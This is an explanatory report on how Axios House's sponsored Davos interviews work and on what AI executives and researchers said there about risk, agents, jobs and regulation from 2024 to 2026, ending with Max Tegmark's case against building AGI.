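# Axios House at Davos: what AI leaders said about risk, 2024 to 2026

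## What is Axios House, and how do its Davos interviews work?

Axios House is a venue in Davos, Switzerland, where the American news company Axios interviews executives, officials and researchers before an audience each January, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Companies sponsor the sessions, and Axios films them and publishes short articles about what the guests said. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI developers, have both given interviews there. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 sessions offer a yearly sample of how people in the industry describe the risks of AI in public. The sample's reliability depends on how Axios produces the interviews and who pays for them.

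### The Forum and the houses on the Promenade

The World Economic Forum is a think tank that brings business and political leaders together in Davos every winter. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, hosted the first meeting there in 1971, and the event now covers much more than business. Jamey Keaten (2026), in *Davos' elite World Economic Forum set to open with pro-business Trump*, put attendance in January 2026 at nearly 3,000, including some 850 chief executives and company chairs and dozens of national leaders. Schwab stepped down in April 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in the Arabic-language *Christine Lagarde Elected President of the World Economic Forum in Davos* that on 4 December 2026 the Forum elected Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, to lead it.

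The official programme runs in the town's Congress Center, and the Forum decides who speaks. Iran's foreign minister was due to speak in 2026, but the speech did not go ahead. The organisers said it would not be right for Iran's government to have a place at the meeting after the deaths of civilians in the country. The Forum does not choose the speakers on the main street, the Promenade. Shopkeepers there rent out their premises for the week, and the tenants turn them into "houses" with their own stages, guests and receptions. Keaten listed Microsoft, TikTok and the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike among the 2026 tenants, along with the governments of Nigeria, Qatar, Ukraine and the United States. The tenants come to promote products, services and national economies.

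Jim VandeHei, Axios' co-founder and chief executive, explained the appeal of Davos in an Axios (2024) newsletter written at the end of a first visit. Travel, beds and floor space there cost so much that people feel obliged to fill their days with half-hour meetings, and a visitor can make ten or more business or reporting contacts in a day. A news company has guests who would take months to book one by one within walking distance, along with the firms that might sponsor an interview. The same newsletter reported that AI dominated the rented storefronts that year, as cryptocurrency had two years earlier, so what people talk about on the Promenade partly follows what companies are trying to sell.

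An executive can speak on the Forum's stage and in several houses in the same week. A remark made "at Davos" may therefore come from a Forum panel, a television interview or a company's reception rather than Axios House.

### Axios and its interviewers

Axios launched in January 2017, promising shorter, more efficient news. Its articles use short paragraphs and bullet points under stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "1 big thing", a style the company calls Smart Brevity. Cox Enterprises, an American conglomerate, bought the company in 2022 for $525 million, according to Wikipedia's article *Axios (website)*.

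Most of the interviewers at Axios House are working journalists. Ina Fried, the chief technology correspondent, has conducted many of the AI interviews, including the 2024 interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, moderates regularly. Courtenay Brown covers business and economics, and Dan Primack is the business editor. Ryan Heath, then the global technology correspondent, moderated in 2024. Nicholas Johnston, by contrast, is Axios' publisher and often interviews the sponsors.

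Axios told people registering for its 2025 events that Axios House would be inside Qualcomm Haus, at Promenade 69, for the third year running. Qualcomm, an American maker of chips for phones and other devices, was therefore both host and sponsor. The 2026 registration page gives the same address, and Qualcomm was again among the sponsors. In 2025 Axios also ran events with the venture capital firm Lightspeed at a second venue, The Lighthouse, and named Primack as their leader. Axios's web page for Axios House Davos 2025 includes interviews from both venues, so "Axios House" is best read as covering both that year.

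By 10 November 2026, Axios had not posted a programme for January 2027 on its Axios House Davos page. Other news companies had already announced plans. Newsweek's *Global Food Systems Forum 2027*, for example, is set for 20 January at a hotel on the Promenade. The missing programme is weak evidence that Axios will stay away, since Axios posted *WATCH DAY 1* (2026), with the opening day's line-up for 2026, on 7 January, only twelve days before the first session.

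### From sponsor to recap

Planning for a session starts with a theme and a sponsor. Axios then books guests, usually two or three besides the sponsor's own, and interviews them on stage. Axios advertises these events as "1:1 conversations", and guests are normally interviewed separately, so those in the same session may not have responded to one another or even heard one another. The sponsor's own conversation is called View From the Top. Viewers elsewhere can watch a livestream, and Axios later posts the video and a short recap article that includes selected remarks, names the moderators and thanks the sponsor.

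DeepMind, the AI laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, paid for an evening reception on 17 January 2023, for example, called "The Promises and Perils of AI". Fried interviewed Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, about the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief executive and chief operating officer, spoke in the View From the Top segment. According to Axios, both stressed the need to understand AI's power and possible consequences, and to build an ethical framework into the work from the start. They contrasted DeepMind's "bold and responsible" method with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

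At the evening event on the perils of AI, a reporter questioned the politician, while the AI developer spoke in a segment it had paid for. The developer's statement may still be sincere, but as evidence it is closer to a company's own publication than to an answer under questioning. This caveat applies to the paid segment, not to Hassabis himself, who returned in 2026 for an ordinary onstage interview.

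Axios covers some sessions beyond the recap, in news stories or its newsletter. In January 2026, Dina Powell McCormick gave her first interview as Meta's president and vice chairman at Axios House, and Axios (2026) published it as a news story. At a 2024 session on AI and the workforce, Clara Shih, then head of Salesforce AI, said that companies were "already seeing productivity gains" from AI. Axios quoted this in its newsletter as evidence of the mood in Davos. The newsletter item named Shih's employer and the venue but did not mention that HP, which sells office computers, had sponsored the session.

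Three terms come up in the AI sessions. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent carries out tasks, such as filling in forms or writing software, rather than only answering questions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Speakers define AGI differently, so two guests who give different dates for it may still agree about what AI will be able to do and when.

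### Who pays, and who decides

Sponsorship is the rule at Axios House. Axios' summary of the 2024 programme lists ten themed sessions after the opening reception. All ten had a sponsor, and in all ten someone from the sponsoring organisation was among the guests. Half of the sessions had AI in the title:

| Session, January 2024 | Sponsor | Sponsor's guest | Other guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building Better AI with Better Data | Gecko Robotics | Jake Loosararian | Arati Prabhakar (White House), Peter Herweck (Schneider Electric) |
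| AI's Impact on the Workforce, Now and in the Future | HP Inc. | Enrique Lores | Clara Shih (Salesforce AI), Euan Blair (Multiverse) |
| AI and the Digital Transformation | Qualcomm | Don McGuire | Lila Ibrahim (Google DeepMind), Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford) |
| The Democratization of AI | Qualcomm | Cristiano Amon | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Alex Karp (Palantir), Eva Maydell (European Parliament) |
| AI & Predictive Technologies | WorldQuant | Igor Tulchinsky | Noubar Afeyan (Flagship Pioneering), Laura Newinski (KPMG) |

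The summary lists the guests together without marking which one came from the sponsor's side. Axios has labeled sponsored segments more clearly elsewhere. Its registration page for The Lighthouse included the note "View From the Top denotes sponsored conversations", and in recaps such as Axios' *Comms leaders talk partnerships, politics and AI at WHCD weekend reception* (2024), a line of text separates the sponsored segment from the rest. At a Washington event in 2026, Axios named Johnston, the publisher, as moderator of the sponsored segment, which kept its reporters out of it.

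Axios' registration pages link to a set of event rules, but a search in December 2026 found no copy, so it is unclear what stops a sponsor from shaping the other interviews. *Growing Advertising Model Puts Reporters and Lawmakers at the Center*, a 2021 Washington Free Beacon article, reported that Axios' website allowed sponsors to give feedback but not to "veto speakers or request an invite be sent to government officials." Johnston told the Free Beacon that sponsors did not dictate guests or content, and compared the events to television news, where politicians give interviews between advertisements. An Axios spokeswoman would not say what sponsors paid.

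The Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, was writing about events in Washington, where the worry was that companies were buying access to legislators. But its answer to Johnston's comparison also applies to Davos. A politician on television seldom discusses the business of the company whose advertisement comes next, whereas an Axios session is often about the sponsor's line of business. In 2024, HP sponsored the session on the workforce, the cyber-insurance company At-Bay sponsored the one on cybersecurity, and Pfizer sponsored the one on trust in health technology.

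Axios' job advertisements show how it divides editorial and commercial work on events. An advertisement for an editorial booker lists choosing "newsmaking speakers" with reporters and editors, overseeing preparatory calls between reporters and speakers, and working with the events business team on logistics. *Director of Events Operations* describes a commercial post that involves working with sponsors on their "defined sponsor integrations" while keeping to editorial standards. Under Axios' *Privacy Policy* (2025), a sponsor may also supply details of people it wants invited, and Axios may share registrations with the sponsor.

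None of these documents shows a sponsor writing a reporter's questions or removing a guest. Other publishers have nonetheless set stricter limits on sponsors. An older Digiday survey, *How publishers navigate the ethics of live events*, quoted an executive of the technology site TechCrunch as saying that sponsors "can't buy their way on stage". Axios House lets sponsors pay to appear on stage, as long as the appearance is labeled. Sponsors are more likely to influence the editorial interviews indirectly, because companies pay for some subjects more readily than for others. An AI developer or a security firm has reasons to sponsor an hour on managing risk, but it is harder to think of a company that would pay for an hour on whether to stop building frontier models.

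Axios's parent company, Cox Enterprises, was one of the 18 organisations that Axios listed as presenting its 2026 programme in Davos. Salesforce was on the equivalent list for 2025, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, appears on the Axios page for that year in conversation with Fried, not with the publisher. A reporter can therefore also interview a sponsor's executive, so readers cannot tell from the company's name alone which kind of conversation took place.

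### What the recaps leave out

Axios' Davos pages for 2025 and 2026 have videos and recaps but no transcripts. Most readers will learn about the interviews from the recaps, which are very short. The recap of the 2023 reception has four sentences on what the speakers said. It doesn't quote Maydell, Hassabis or Ibrahim directly or include any of Fried's questions. According to one of the four sentences, EU policymakers were trying to set guardrails without holding back European industry, but readers can't tell whether this was Maydell's account or background from Axios.

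These omissions matter for anyone studying risk framing, meaning which harms speakers name, how serious they make them sound, and whom they hold responsible for preventing them. Without the question, a reader cannot know whether a guest brought up job losses unprompted or was asked about them. Recap writers can also easily drop a speaker's qualifications when looking for a headline quote, and they may leave out a harm that the speaker discussed for five minutes.

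The recaps are most reliable on who appeared, what title they were given, who paid for the event, and which remarks Axios thought worth repeating. A direct quotation is good evidence that the speaker used those words, but only the video can show whether a guest played down or ignored a danger.

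## What did Sam Altman and the other AI guests say in 2024?

On Wednesday 17 January 2024, Ina Fried interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on stage at Axios House. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, a little over a year earlier, and its board had fired Altman and then taken him back two months before the interview. The interview was part of a lunchtime session called "The Democratization of AI", which also included separate interviews with Alex Karp of the software company Palantir and the European politician Eva Maydell. Altman talked mostly about products and about problems already in the news, such as election misinformation and copyright. Axios' story about the interview mentions the idea that AI could destroy humanity, but in the reporter's words, not in a quoted answer.

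Fried livestreamed the conversation to Instagram through the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses she was wearing. Altman told her it was "a little weird". According to Axios, her colleague Ryan Heath had suggested the idea that morning, and she got a few minutes of training at Meta's house nearby.

### Altman's answers, and what became of them

Altman's answer to a question about values gave Axios the headline of its main story, *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024). He expected future products to allow "quite a lot of individual customization", so that the same system would give different answers to people with different values. If a country said that all gay people should be killed, going along with it would be "well out of bounds", but he thought OpenAI would have to put up with some uses that he personally disagreed with and another culture might accept. His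 example was so extreme that few people in the room would have disputed it, so it gives little idea of where OpenAI would draw the line in harder cases. Axios added that answers might also depend on where a user lives, but when asked about this, Altman called the question of countries "somewhat less important". He has since doubted that people want to do the customising themselves. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* quotes him as saying that "almost no one" wants to set sliders for ChatGPT's behaviour.

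Altman's top priority was OpenAI's next big model, probably to be called GPT-5, which would "be able to do a lot, lot more" than existing ones. In Axios's (2024) recap of the session, he argued that what matters most is that "the generalized intelligence keeps increasing", rather than that a model can handle a new kind of input or solve one new problem. He said this increase lets a model work through longer and more complex problems more accurately. He thought it was one of the few things that set AI apart from every earlier technology. He also expected AI to speed up scientific discovery greatly, though not in 2024. A general rise in ability also makes dangers harder to list in advance, but none of the published accounts reports Altman saying so.

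GPT-5 took almost nineteen months to arrive. Altman presented it in a podcast interview dated 8 August 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. In September 2026 he again described a coming model to Axios, this time adding a warning that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). OpenAI had designated that model, Astra, as its first at the "critical" level of cyber capability, which under the company's own rules calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the US government had reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme.

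Altman was worried about the more than 60 elections due around the world in 2024. The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024) quotes him from the Axios session as "nervous about this", and reports that he thought it was good to be nervous. OpenAI did not yet know which threats would arise, and he wanted to avoid "fighting the last war". He did not say how many staff would work on the problem, and rejected the idea that a large team would solve it. Axios pointed out that Meta and TikTok had far more people on election security. Headcount is a rough measure, as Altman argued. The Post's 2023 reporting offers a better one, because it found that OpenAI was not enforcing its existing rules on political targeting. Days after the interview, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Axios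 (2024) called it the first known case of OpenAI restricting AI in a political campaign.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by copying its articles on a wide scale. Altman said that OpenAI did not need the newspaper's content. *Sam Altman At Davos* (Ponieman, 2024) quotes his reason, that models need less training data as they get better at reasoning. Yet he would not commit to building a model only from licensed and public-domain material. He said that OpenAI could respect a publisher's opt-out, but that other sites had copied Times articles without attribution "all over the web" and the company could not avoid training on those copies.

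Axios published two slightly different versions of this answer. In the main story, Altman wishes he had "an easy yes or no answer", while Morrone (2024), in its AI newsletter *Axios AI+*, quotes him as saying "an easy answer". The meaning is the same, but at least one quotation is not word for word.

Altman also defended OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers such as the Associated Press and Axel Springer. Axios later became a partner, and Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk was criticising the partnership by January 2025. TNW's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* notes that Axios discloses a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI and says it keeps its editorial independence. The partnership is especially relevant to Axios' 2026 interviews with Altman.

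OpenAI had recently removed "military and warfare" from its usage policy. Altman told Fried that the company allowed military use because it wanted to support the US government, but that there were many things "we have to start slowly on". In a Bloomberg interview, also in Davos, OpenAI executives named cybersecurity software and preventing suicide among veterans as uses, according to Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*.

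Two years later, OpenAI was much more involved in military work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes a February 2026 memo in which Altman ruled out AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI also made a deal that extended a $200 million Pentagon contract to classified uses. According to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*, he told employees that operational decisions belonged to the defense secretary alone, and admitted that the rollout had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Semafor quotes him as saying he was "terrified" of a world where AI companies act as if they had more power than the government. He had talked in 2024 as though OpenAI would set the pace of its military work, but by 2026 he was keeping a few prohibitions and leaving the rest to elected officials.

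Altman mostly joked about his dismissal. Asked what he had learned in 2023, he said "something about board members", and he advised other chief executives not to let "important but not urgent problems fester". Axios, not Altman, attributed the conflict to a debate over growth and guardrails. *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls firing saga 'ridiculous' and has a softer tone* (Davies, 2024) repeats the board's stated reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. NDTV reported that at a Forum panel the next day, Altman cited a board that had become too small as an example of a problem the company had let linger.

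Fried also asked about Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist who had helped remove Altman. Altman had no news on whether Sutskever would return to a senior role and was not sure of his "exact status" as an employee. Axios wrote that Sutskever had resigned after the affair, but he had lost only his board seat and did not leave the company until May 2024. When he left, Semafor cited reports that nobody had seen him in the office since the attempt to oust Altman. He then started a company devoted to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

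### Did Fried ask about the end of humanity?

Altman's investments ranged from nuclear fusion to chip-making. Axios wrote that many people wondered whether he was paying enough attention to "overseeing a technology he says could destroy humanity". His quoted reply addressed only the concern about his attention. "OpenAI is what I am doing", he said, calling it a "misrepresentation" to suggest that he was engaged in projects that did not support the company.

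The story doesn't show that Fried asked about human extinction or that Altman brought it up. The newsletter version has the same sentence, and the recap, the Post and Ponieman don't quote him on the subject either. Axios sent readers to its Instagram account for the full stream, but a search in December 2026 found neither the recording nor a transcript. A long exchange about extinction seems unlikely, because at least one of these accounts would probably have reported a striking answer, but they could easily have left out a brief question and a bland reply.

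Axios had grounds for the description. In a February 2023 blog post, which VentureBeat cited that week, Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, "could cause grievous harm to the world". He sounded much calmer in Davos. He told Bloomberg that AGI "will change the world much less than we all think", and in a conversation hosted by The Economist he predicted that people would "freak out for two weeks" and then go back to their lives.

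Altman discussed safety on other stages. According to the summary of The Economist's *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision for a world*, the interviewer raised existential risk with him and Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. At the Forum panel, Altman said there was room for optimism about getting AI to follow a set of values, but that current techniques would not scale to much more powerful systems. Whiting (2024) quotes him in *Davos 2024* as saying, "We're going to need to invent new things." This is a more serious admission than anything in the published accounts of the Axios interview.

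### Karp and Maydell

Alex Karp was gloomier about who would benefit from AI. He co-founded and runs Palantir, which sells data software to companies, governments and armed forces. He told Mike Allen that much of America's economic growth would come from AI and other software that works, and that the gains would probably go to "a very, very small number of people". In Axios' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* (2024), he predicted that strong militaries and software companies would get stronger while people in a weaker position got "much weaker". He also predicted that about 95% of the world's top technology companies would be American within ten years. Axios used his word "dislocation" to describe the political and social result.

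Karp said that growth with a "crazy political situation" was much better than calm politics without growth, so he was not arguing for slower development. Palantir stood to gain from the future he described. By November 2025 he was stressing the danger more. In Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), he warned that AI could lead to dysfunction and even violence unless workers at all levels shared in the benefits.

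His forecast seems at odds with the title "The Democratization of AI". Cristiano Amon, whose company Qualcomm sponsored the session, took wider access to mean AI models running on phones, PCs and cars as well as in the cloud. Both men could be right, since people can own a phone with a capable model on it without getting a share of the profits.

Maydell had worked on the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had reached a political deal on it in December 2023, but the last parts were not due to apply until 2026, and Axios asked how she would deal with the gap. She relied on the companies, many of which she believed were already preparing because they could see the EU, the G7 and the United Nations acting. She said some European AI firms had been uncertain about rules for general-purpose systems, but she trusted them to want democratic values in their products. In the quoted remarks, she did not mention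 any way to make companies comply before the law applied.

She was more specific about elections. The Post reported from the same event that she was drafting recommendations for AI companies and hoped 2024 would not be the year people lost trust in democratic processes because of disinformation. The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024. Nover's *How to govern the unknown* describes the Act's demands on makers of generative models such as GPT-4 as basic transparency requirements.

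### The programme and the mood in Davos

Five of the eleven session titles on Axios' 2024 list name AI, counting the opening reception, but none contains the word "risk" or "safety". The nearest are "Cybersecurity for the Other 90%" and "Building Trust in Innovative Health Technology". A year earlier, the title of Axios' Davos reception had mentioned the perils of AI. Titles are a crude measure, because Altman and Maydell both talked about election misinformation in a session whose title doesn't suggest the topic. There was still interest in the subject. On 16 January, Axios (2024) reported a Deloitte survey of 2,800 directors and executives in which only one in four thought their organisation was well prepared for AI governance and risks.

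Reporters disagreed about the mood that week. The Post described growing anxiety over misinformation, lost jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. Chris Padilla, who ran government affairs at IBM, told the paper that the talk in 2023 had been "gee whiz" and that people now asked what the risks were. But Axios' newsletter called the mood "buoyant", and *AI optimists outnumber pessimists at Davos* (Gordon and Murray, 2024) reported that optimists led by about three to one in a show of hands at one dinner.

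These accounts are compatible, since an executive can expect large profits from AI and still worry about fake videos. The Post contrasted the "concrete hazards" people were discussing with far-off fears of AI ending humanity, and Air Street Press (2024) wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had fallen down the agenda. Altman's interview fits this shift in attention from human extinction to more immediate risks.

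Axios' *In Davos, divided optimism about AI* cited an Ipsos survey of 31 countries in which trust in AI and enthusiasm for it tended to be higher in emerging markets. Zeblon Vilakazi, who heads Wits University in Johannesburg, said that people at the leading edge of the technology see dangers while those receiving it see only opportunity, and that "our biggest fear is to be left out".

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim*, Ibrahim, another Axios House guest that week, said she was "more optimistic" than a year before, and pointed to developers working with each other and with governments to manage the risks. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, expected the mood to turn, predicting that the next year's big subject in Davos would be "the unintended consequences of going all-in on AI".

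## Why did AI agents and jobs dominate in 2025?

VandeHei's forecast about unintended consequences was a single line in Axios' newsletter of 20 January 2024, a few sentences after he wrote that people who thought AI was overhyped were "missing the moment". The forecast was about half right. Guests raised unintended consequences at Axios House in 2025, but the week's main subject was AI agents and their expected effect on office work.

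Axios' headlines are a rough measure of which topics dominated. Its web page for the week lists nine recaps, and its mid-week round-up, *The latest*, adds six more. Five of the 15 headlines are about agents or a workforce that mixes people and AI. Four mention a risk: wasted money, AI companies taking creators' work, damage to teenagers' mental health, and machines outsmarting people.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, came closest to what VandeHei had predicted. In Axios' *Social media threatens teen mental health, expert says* (2025), Harris argued that companies that make money from users' attention will keep finding new ways to hold it, whatever their moderation rules. He hoped that lawsuits like those against the companion app Character.AI would discourage companies from marketing chatbots to minors, who could develop "digital attachment disorders". Bill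 Gross, the founder of ProRata AI, called AI "unbelievable, unstoppable, incredible, but also shoplifting content". His company was selling a system that traces which sources an AI answer drew on and gives them half the revenue. It had signed up more than 400 publications, according to Axios' *ProRata AI plans to pay creators despite era of AI "shoplifting content"* (2025).

### Agents as products and as colleagues

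Agents were a new subject at Davos. In Axios' *AI agents can successfully advise executive leaders, Accenture CEO says* (2025), Julie Sweet, who runs the consulting firm Accenture, recalled that a year earlier the topic was "not the buzz it is now". Developers had since begun to release agents. In October 2024, Anthropic released a tool for operating a computer, and Google demonstrated a similar one in December. On 19 January, the day before the first Axios session, VandeHei and Mike Allen reported in Axios (2025) that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents".

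Two days later Ina Fried interviewed Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, in a session that Qualcomm sponsored. Weil expected 2025 to be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". His examples in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* were modest ones, filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. When Fried asked about workers' anxiety, he encouraged people to try the tools so they could learn how AI was likely to affect their workplace and "participate in the change", according to the AI newsletter that Morrone helps edit. This advice is sensible for workers whose jobs will change but less useful to those whose jobs will disappear, because knowing how to use ChatGPT gives an employee no say in how many people the employer keeps.

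Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was blunter on 22 January, telling Fried that today's chief executives would be the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings". His evidence was Salesforce's own customer support, which receives 36,000 inquiries a week. Axios' *Hybrid human and AI workforce is coming, CEO says* reports that the company resolved 5,000 more than normal with AI agents. If both numbers refer to a week, the extra 5,000 equal about one in seven of the inquiries received. Benioff's published remarks don't include how many inquiries the staff resolved before, or whether customers were satisfied. Salesforce also sells the agents, under the name Agentforce.

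Benioff acknowledged that the support figure has a consequence for jobs. Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* reported that he was thinking of ways to "redeploy" support staff into sales because they "don't have as much to do". Other guests also described AI as a member of staff. Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025) reported that Bill Ford, who runs the investment firm General Atlantic, had added a non-voting AI member to its investment committee.

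The day after Benioff's interview, the newsletter that Morrone co-edits led with a criticism of this language. "The 'AI worker' trap" argued that an agent is a way to automate white-collar work and is no more a worker than a typewriter is. The metaphor suits business software companies because they usually charge per employee using the product, so their revenue falls if AI lets a customer employ fewer people. If they sell "AI workers" instead, they can set the price against a salary and charge more than they could for software, while the customer still saves money. The newsletter warned that such talk pleases executives and alienates their employees. Yet Axios had used the metaphor itself in its Benioff recap, which explains in the writer's own words that AI agents are "also known as the digital labor force".

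### Doubts about the returns

Many buyers were not yet convinced of AI's value. Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* reported that Microsoft and Google had recently cut the prices of their business chatbots because companies would not pay an extra $20 or $30 per employee per month for benefits they could not yet define. The cuts are better evidence of weak demand than anything said on stage, since neither company had a reason to make them if demand was strong.

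Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who had also spoken at Axios House in 2024, told Fried that "billions of dollars are being wasted". He thought AI had barely affected productivity so far. In Axios' *Billions of dollars are being wasted on AI, Stanford expert says* (2025), he explained this with what he calls the productivity J-curve. When a company adopts a major technology, it first spends money and time on training people and rearranging work, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson cited electricity, the steam engine and early computers as precedents. The theory is plausible, but an investment that follows a J-curve looks the same in its early years as one that fails, so no one could tell from the low returns of 2025 which kind companies had made.

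In Axios' *All eyes on AI agents for business in 2025, leaders say* (2025), Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that companies training the largest models still had to show that they could earn back the billions they had invested. Companies building applications could rent those models for "cents or dollars", and he argued that their returns already looked good. Ng blamed slow progress at large firms on "protective DNA", which required every new idea to pass marketing, legal, PR and ethics reviews. He recommended building prototypes in a closed-off environment, then developing the promising ones.

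Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells AI models to businesses, thought customers were choosing tasks that were "too easy". He advised them to pick three projects important enough to make or break the company. He also argued that AI can't do the most valuable work without access to a firm's most sensitive data, which is why Cohere runs its models inside customers' own systems.

Navrina Singh, the chief executive of Credo AI, disagreed with Ng's complaint about ethics review, saying that companies that built in AI governance from the design stage were more competitive. Credo AI sells governance software, so Singh had as much to gain from this view as an agent company had from the opposite one. Liz Centoni of Cisco, a sponsor, gave the most cautious forecast about agents. She predicted in the paid segment that they would take a "long time" to become a reality because they made existing problems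 with transparency worse. She compared the change to an intern "graduating to a full-time job".

### The new policy in Washington

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on Monday 20 January 2025, the day of the first Axios sessions, and immediately revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. On Tuesday Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to build data centres. The partners committed $100 billion at the start and up to $500 billion over four years. Elon Musk wrote that they "don't actually have the money", which Sam Altman denied. Axios also listed MGX among its sponsors for the week in Davos.

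On Thursday Trump signed a new order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. As Morrone's newsletter pointed out, federal agencies had already carried out much of Biden's order, but the duty to share safety results was gone and Trump had offered no alternative.

Elsewhere in Davos, American executives mostly welcomed the change. DW's *WEF* (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind telling Bloomberg that the administration was taking advice from people "who really understand what's happening at the cutting edge". But Harrick Vin of Tata Consultancy Services told DW that everyone would have to be careful about what they let machines do.

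Gary Cohn, the vice chairman of IBM and an economic adviser in Trump's first term, argued against overregulation at Axios House on 22 January. He said America's advantages are capital, creativity and entrepreneurial spirit, and that heavy rules would waste them and "let someone else win". But he wanted AI regulated when it is used for an activity that is already regulated. He saw no reason for the government to intervene if a mapping app sends someone five steps out of the way, but he did see one if a doctor types a patient's symptoms into an AI system and gets a diagnosis, because medicine is a regulated industry.

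Cohn's rule is clear and would cover many everyday uses of AI. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which a company trains before anyone knows whether customers will use it for maps or medicine. Biden's order had placed a duty on developers at that stage, and no industry regulator would automatically take over that duty.

Sponsors and guests would have made their plans before the inauguration, so the new policy was probably not the reason agents were on the Axios programme. But the policy made competition with China an easy answer to questions about safety. Harris objected to that answer in his interview, saying that countries were also in a race for the "long-term survival of our societies".

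### Tegmark's case for not building AGI

Max Tegmark disagreed with the premise of most of the week's discussions. He is a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. At a session that Fried and Courtenay Brown moderated on 20 January, he said it was not "a foregone conclusion" that people would build AGI that could outsmart everyone. He didn't doubt that they could, but said "we might just not want to". He asked why anyone was obsessed with building "some kind of digital god that's going to replace us" when powerful tools could empower people instead.

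Axios quotes only a few sentences, but Tegmark had made the full argument in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He claims that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it, and so will everyone else. Tegmark therefore calls the contest between the United States and China a suicide race, which, unlike an arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AGI, even without a treaty.

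Tegmark's alternative is what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it can deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and companies could sell any tool that met them. An AGI developer would have to estimate the risk numerically, as the builder of a nuclear reactor does, and wait until it could show the risk was low enough. The US and China could then press other countries to adopt similar rules. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" in a talk that November, reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

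Companies and governments decide separately how autonomous to make their AI systems, and each can gain from a slightly more autonomous system whatever the others do. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why. A tool gives its answer to a person, who has to check it and act on it. If the person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed, so a competitor that removes the person will win. Branwen adds that agents learn better because they can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run.

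Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei made the same reply about competition between countries in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue because there would be no way to enforce an agreement against them. This enforcement problem would exist even if Anthropic didn't build frontier models.

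Tegmark has a partial answer to both. He defines a tool by whether people can control it, and he counts self-driving cars as tools, so he could accept many of the agents that Branwen expects to win. He also thinks that no government would want an AGI that took away its own power. That holds only if governments believe AGI would escape control, and Amodei's side expects to keep control. Even a government that shared Tegmark's fear would have to decide which of many small, profitable increases in autonomy went too far. These objections don't refute Tegmark's claim that AGI is not inevitable, but his claim that it is preventable depends on rules and inspections that did not exist in January 2025, when the United States had just dropped one of the few duties it had.

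Others have argued about whether the course of AI is inevitable. *The future of AI is already written*, by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, compares humanity to a stream that barriers can only delay on its way into a valley. Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" that gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

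Axios' recap included very little of this. *It's not a "foregone conclusion" that AI will outsmart humans, expert says* opens with companies using AI to augment people rather than replace them, and its "Why it matters" line is about workers who fear for their jobs. Tegmark was talking about AI replacing humanity, but the shared word "replace" makes his remarks fit a story about employment. The recap doesn't mention losing control of AI. It gives more space to David Ko, the chief executive of the meditation app Calm, whose users had complained that an AI-powered sleep story "wasn't very calming".

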